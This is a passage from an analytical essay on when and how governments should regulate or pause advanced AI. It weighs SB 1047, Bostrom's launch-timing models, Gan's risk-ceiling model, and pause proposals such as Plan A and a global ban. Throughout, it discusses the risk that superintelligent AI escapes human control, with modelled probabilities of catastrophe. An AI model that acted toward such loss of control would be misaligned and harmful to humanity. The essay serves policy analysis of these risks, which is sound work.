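SB 1047 shows how early rules can become outdated. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Legislators would have had to pass a new law to correct the threshold.

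Rinehart's argument resembles the case for delaying the flood barrier, but it assumes that the option to regulate stays open. While the government waits, companies can take irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights, much as the developer could in the wilderness example.

He also claims that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. This would be reasonable if detection reliably came before the point of no return and governments had a response ready. He doesn't argue that either condition holds, and governments would have to prepare the response in advance.

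Real options theory is not a case for having no rules, either. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat regulation as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They recommend erring on the side of caution because the harm from AI could be nearly existential. They also recommend monitoring the effects and being willing to reopen decisions. Waiting is most attractive for laws that would be hard to repeal, whereas a reporting rule with an expiry date commits a government to much less.

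### The case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but become able to regulate well at short notice. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what form the risks will take, but Winter and Bullock expect such a powerful technology to need some government oversight. Building the institutions for this would take years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists to start.

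Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take a long time. Winter and Bullock warn that if this work begins only when the risks are unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. The invented forecast from the previous section illustrates how much preparation could help. Suppose a clear warning comes at the start of 2029. A government that then needs five years to put rules into effect has a 43% chance of acting before the point of no return. If it has already done three years of the work, the chance is 58%.

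Many of the measures they propose are cheap:

- reports from AI companies to a government agency, and public safety plans that independent auditors can check
- legal protection for employees who reveal serious dangers
- more government testing of models, and secure ways for agencies and allied countries to share what they learn
- rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, with definitions that an agency can update

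A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would, by their estimate, have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock also answer people who want governments to stay out of AI altogether. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, even though some early rules on nuclear power may have done more harm than good. If AI becomes important enough to national security, governments will intervene anyway, and they are more likely to do it badly if they are unprepared.

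They would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. The same reasoning could justify measures that slow AI down, which they mostly oppose. They reply that slower progress could also do enormous harm, since powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. That is a fair reason to treat delay differently from spending, but it depends on a judgement about whether AI is more likely to prevent catastrophes or cause them. For that judgement, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

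Preparation also takes time. Winter and Bullock wrote in April, before Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right, institutions that take years to build will not be ready. Regulatory capacity also helps only if governments decide to use it. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules might become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, but people will disagree about when those conditions are met. Governments could reduce this disagreement by deciding beforehand which test results or incidents would trigger which rules.

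### The case for restricting AI now

People who want immediate restrictions think governments already have enough evidence, or will never get enough in time. Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues expect human extinction if developers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. They think only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert it. On this view, observing weaker systems for more years has little value.

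Irving's argument also works for people who are less certain. If nobody can settle the main disagreements before the point of no return, a government that waits for agreement has in effect decided to let development continue. Uncertainty is then no better a reason to continue than to stop, and the decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. An unnecessary pause would delay the benefits of AI, perhaps by years, while wrongly continuing could end human history. The Irish Times opinion piece *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) accepts that slowing AI would be practically and politically hard, but supports it anyway.

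Critics can point to a 2023 open letter, signed by many prominent people, that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is a good point about the systems of the past three years, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, just as Challenger's nine successful missions were weak evidence that its tenth would succeed.

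Winter and Bullock object that if democracies restrict AI, authoritarian states will probably carry on developing it, so the total risk may not fall. They also see no realistic chance of a treaty or a moratorium on data centres in the near future. The first objection is serious if only one country restricts AI, but much less so if all the leading AI powers enforce the restriction. The second is a prediction about politics, and public reaction to AI incidents could prove it wrong.

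A harder problem for supporters is deciding when a restriction should end. If years without harm are not evidence of safety, people can give the same reason for keeping the restriction every year, and it could last as long as the disagreement about AI. Supporters of a temporary restriction should therefore name in advance the test results or safety methods that would persuade them to lift it.

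## Slowing AI development: what delay buys and what it costs

In the earlier model of delay, waiting did harm because people postponed a protective measure. Slowing AI development instead postpones the danger, which gives people more time to prepare. The longest possible delay would be best if advanced AI were only dangerous, but it might also cure diseases, stop pandemics or help to prevent wars, in which case slowing it down would postpone protection too.

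### What a very long delay costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom supposed that each could support about ten billion people. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

He nevertheless concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use the galaxies' resources at a steady rate for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of the total, which is also the average loss from a 1% risk of losing everything.

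This calculation counts the resources wasted during the delay but not the background hazard, which is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Including that hazard greatly shortens the delay that a given cut in AI risk can justify. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels out a one-point cut in the risk from AI. The 10-million-year figure applies only to a civilisation that faces almost no background hazard while it waits.

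The future may also be worth less than Bostrom assumed. Harris's *Summary* describes a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk matters more when the overall risk is low. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about five centuries, so surviving this century gains relatively little. At 0.1% a century, it can expect to last about a thousand centuries. Thorstad's argument is weaker if safe superintelligence would permanently end the period of high risk, as the next calculation assumes.

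### A rule for when to launch

Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Safety research lowers p at a rate g per year, and m is the background hazard. Assume that a successful launch removes the background hazard. A launch after t years then succeeds with probability

e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch itself. Waiting slightly longer helps if the second factor grows by a larger proportion than the first shrinks, which happens when g × p is greater than m × (1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two are equal, and solving for p gives

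p = m/(m + g)

Suppose that p is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. Launching immediately succeeds 80% of the time. The best plan depends on the background hazard:

| Background hazard per year | Launch when p falls to | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80% |

The right value of m depends on whose survival counts. For humanity as a whole, m is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than the AI being launched. An estimate of 0.1% a year is already fairly gloomy, since it compounds to about 10% over a century. At 1% a year, the figure is 63%. For someone who cares only about people alive today, m is their yearly chance of dying, which is far higher because nearly all of them will die within a century. A government that expects to lose a war might use an even higher value and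 launch a system that everyone else would consider much too dangerous.

Slow progress on safety widens the disagreement. If p falls by only 2% a year, someone who puts m at 0.1% should wait 72 years, while someone who puts it at 1% should launch at once. Without any progress on safety, waiting gains nothing for any positive m.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what would be best for people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Forgoing superintelligence, like refusing the operation, is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

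His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

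This holds for any x below about 97%. The figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% is also the answer to an unusual question, since hardly anyone has to choose between launching today and never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait for safety to improve, they accept much less risk. His formula gives these waiting times:

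| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety improves very slowly, people would die of other causes before waiting did much good. When it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months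 to a few years.

Under the timing rule, the pause should be short. With m at 2.5%, if the risk halves every year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3.5%. If the risk then falls by only 2% a year, more waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 56%. It is already far lower, so people should launch.

The most obvious criticism is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves them for later work. The paper is consistent with his 2003 paper, where he wrote that people who care mainly about those now alive should give more weight to speed. But the 97% figure doesn't apply for anyone who thinks extinction would be bad mainly because of the lives it would prevent.

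Another criticism is that few people would value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom agrees that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. When he accounts for this caution, the best delays become longer, but most remain modest. He also considers the view that about 70 years is enough for anyone, which would favour a much longer delay. He replies that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a year of life for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives, but not that young people should risk the decades they can already expect.

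The model also overstates the harm of delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that rate gives people an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people are far from old age. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate increases the best wait from 8 months to about ten years. The case for haste is therefore considerably weaker than the model implies, even for people alive today.

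Bostrom does not claim that his results justify any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. If it exempted national security, the work might move into military projects with less public oversight. A pause might also produce rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger.

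### Limiting both danger and delay

Governments that slow AI may want to promise both that the danger will stay below some limit and that the delay will be too short for a rival country to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises.

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that protects against every later model:

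danger per month = (danger from running the current model + danger from advancing to the next) × e^(−S)

Gan applies this to the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. The regulator limits this risk to about 5% a month for the whole industry, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, which leaves at most 30 months to make the final model safe.

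Without any safety knowledge, the danger from running the final model would be 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan proposes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety. It then repeats the development path it would otherwise have followed, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so it needs only an eighth of it to advance at the original pace, instead of half. The rest goes to safety research. (Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.)

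At 69% productivity, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario. Customers receive no services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. A regulator who could be confident that safety research was at least as productive as assumed could choose a version that reduces customers' loss to 4.1% and also leaves a risk of about 8%.

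The drop from 75% to 8% is calculated from assumed numbers and is not a forecast. Gan takes the 75%, the 18 months and the year's lead over rivals from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the same group's judgement that a government-enforced cap on risk could cut the danger to about 40%, treating the cap as a 12-month pause and working out how productive research would have to be to have that effect. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control.

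The 57% and 69% would stay the same if the starting risk were lower, provided the regulator lowered the monthly limit in the same proportion, but they would change if safety knowledge went out of date. If half of it were lost as AI advanced, the 12-month policy would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development by restricting the computing power used for capabilities could be harmful. In one version, it raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points because the company runs each dangerous model for longer.

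The limit on monthly danger is also weaker than it sounds, because a 5% danger every month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's policy has a much lower total risk because the danger stays far below the limit for most of the period.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause because they make different assumptions about safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best because what researchers learn protects every later model, and a year's pause at the beginning cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If the productivity of safety research instead triples as AI improves, and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, the best time for a 12-month pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. Even so, waiting lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%, so a regulator who does not know which assumption is right loses little by pausing early.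 Waiting too long is worse, because a late pause cannot undo the danger from models companies have already run.

### Five proposals

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that this has changed and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

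Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws that limit how fast AI can improve AI, but described a complete stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, gaining a year would take 26 of Anthropic's waits, or four to six of the longer ones Amodei proposes. The voluntary measures show that a leading company can slow down, but they provide only a small part of the time he says is needed.

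In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. These objections are a good reason to want public rules and outside inspectors, which Amodei also asks for, but they do not show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further. Under it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public, and ensure that each can destroy the other's computing power if the agreement fails. The launch post, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the same scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive government action.

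In the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records. The planners think this would find 98.5% of them. The chips would move to data centres that both sides can inspect, and companies would keep developing AI under a shared capability limit that rises over time. In the mid-2030s, the countries would halt development when AI systems roughly match the greatest human experts, and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

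The planners also fear going too slowly. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might become dangerous after a decade or more, and better technology might eventually let anyone train a dangerous model on ordinary equipment. So they want to finish within a decade or two, much longer than the pause Bostrom favours but far shorter than an indefinite ban.

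The technology for inspecting data centres would take one to two years to prepare. That is fast enough for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2030, but it may be too slow if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect. The two countries might then have to shut down large data centres first and build the inspection system afterwards. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says the group is still very uncertain about the best strategy and wants people to work out rival plans in equal detail.

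Ord favours a moratorium, a halt to development that is intended to be temporary. People can use the timing rule to help decide when to lift one, but only if they can estimate both the remaining risk and the speed of progress on safety. Bostrom thinks regulators could instead allow deployment once a system meets a safety standard. He considers this better than an outright ban in theory, but doubts that anyone could define the standard precisely enough.

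Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They believe disaster is almost certain with present methods, in which case a short pause achieves little unless it leads to a completely different approach. The ban is reasonable on their assumptions, but much harder to defend for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects it to fall quickly.

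People who would rather race ahead usually argue that AI will do enormous good, that the danger is small, or that a worse government will build it first. If m is 0.1% and safety improves by 10% a year, launching at once is best for humanity only if the risk is below 1%. For someone who uses Bostrom's 2.5% for m instead, launching at once is best at any risk below 20%. Those who fear that a worse government will build AI first accept the danger but think slowing down would increase it.

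| Proposal | What slows or stops | Who has to take part | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | The rate at which companies improve AI | One company at first, then others and governments | No fixed date |
| Plan A | Training above a shared, rising limit | The United States and China | Around 2040 |
| Moratorium | All development of the systems it covers | At least one national government | On a set date or condition |
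| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Advanced AI, its infrastructure and algorithm research | All countries | No fixed date |
| Racing ahead | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |

### Rivals

If only one country or company slows down, a less careful rival may take the lead. Suppose that the leader could launch now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and reduce the risk to 10%. A rival that overtook it would launch with a 40% risk. If q is the chance of being overtaken, waiting leads to a total risk of

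10% + 30% × q

Waiting is better as long as q is below one third. If the rival were as careful as the leader and launched with a risk of only 20%, waiting would lower the total risk for any q below 100%. The objection therefore depends on both how much more dangerous the rival would be and how close behind it is.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, presumably because the rival could no longer learn from the leader's advances. That would let the leader pause for several months and stay ahead. A company has less room to pause if, as Bostrom thinks, the best one is only a few months ahead of its competitors. He finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use up its lead by pausing, since this needs no new government powers and ends automatically when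 someone catches up.

A longer delay needs an agreement. Plan A argues that China might accept one because it has similar fears about AI and is behind in the race, so it would gain from an enforced agreement that kept the countries level. But a country can want an agreement and still cheat, so the plan relies on inspecting chips rather than on trust. The experiments on cooperation also give reason for caution, because groups usually cooperated less when they did not know where the threshold was.

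Companies may race to build AGI even if they think racing is a bad idea. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. With enough companies, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A binding agreement could then benefit the racing companies, but it would not help against a rival that believes the danger is small.

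### Catching up after a pause

If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI development may jump suddenly when the pause ends. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed doubles each time computing power quadruples. Research could therefore go twice as fast as before after a one-year pause, and eight times as fast after a three-year pause. Bostrom worries that such a jump would be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

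In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause can reduce the danger. Even if researchers learn nothing about safety, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly 5 percentage points. The company waits with a fairly safe model and then moves more quickly through the dangerous stages, so it spends less time running dangerous systems. This result depends on the assumption that each advance is equally dangerous however fast the company makes it. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, faster advances would be more dangerous, which could reverse the result.

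Governments can also limit the jump. Gan's policy of repeating the original path a year late does this by giving most of the extra computing power to safety research. In Plan A, the limit on capabilities rises gradually, so companies cannot use all their new chips at once to make AI more capable. A pause that simply expires has no such limit, so governments that introduce one should decide in advance how fast development may go when it restarts.

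### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Each time the launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. The people in charge each time might be young and healthy enough to gain from waiting, even though their predecessors had died waiting. A tightly enforced global ban is more likely to become permanent than a pause by one company, because no competitor is free to catch up and end it.

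In the example where m is 1%, waiting eight years raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%. If a permanent pause were as bad as an AI catastrophe, a 5% chance of a permanent pause would cancel that gain. In the example where m is 0.1%, the chance of a permanent pause would have to be about 17% to cancel the gain from waiting.

A pause that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 definition, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. But a later generation can end a pause, so a pause is as bad as extinction only if no one can ever end it. An enforcement system powerful enough to make a pause permanent would be a form of lock-in, which is a reason to limit the system's powers and require countries to renew them.

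Treaties have more often ended too soon. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, according to *Introducing Plan A*, and the last major arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. An AI agreement would be under more pressure than these, because leaving it would become more profitable as chips improved.

A century-long ban would fall between these cases. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, it would lower humanity's chance of surviving until the launch by about ten percentage points, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. But nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended.
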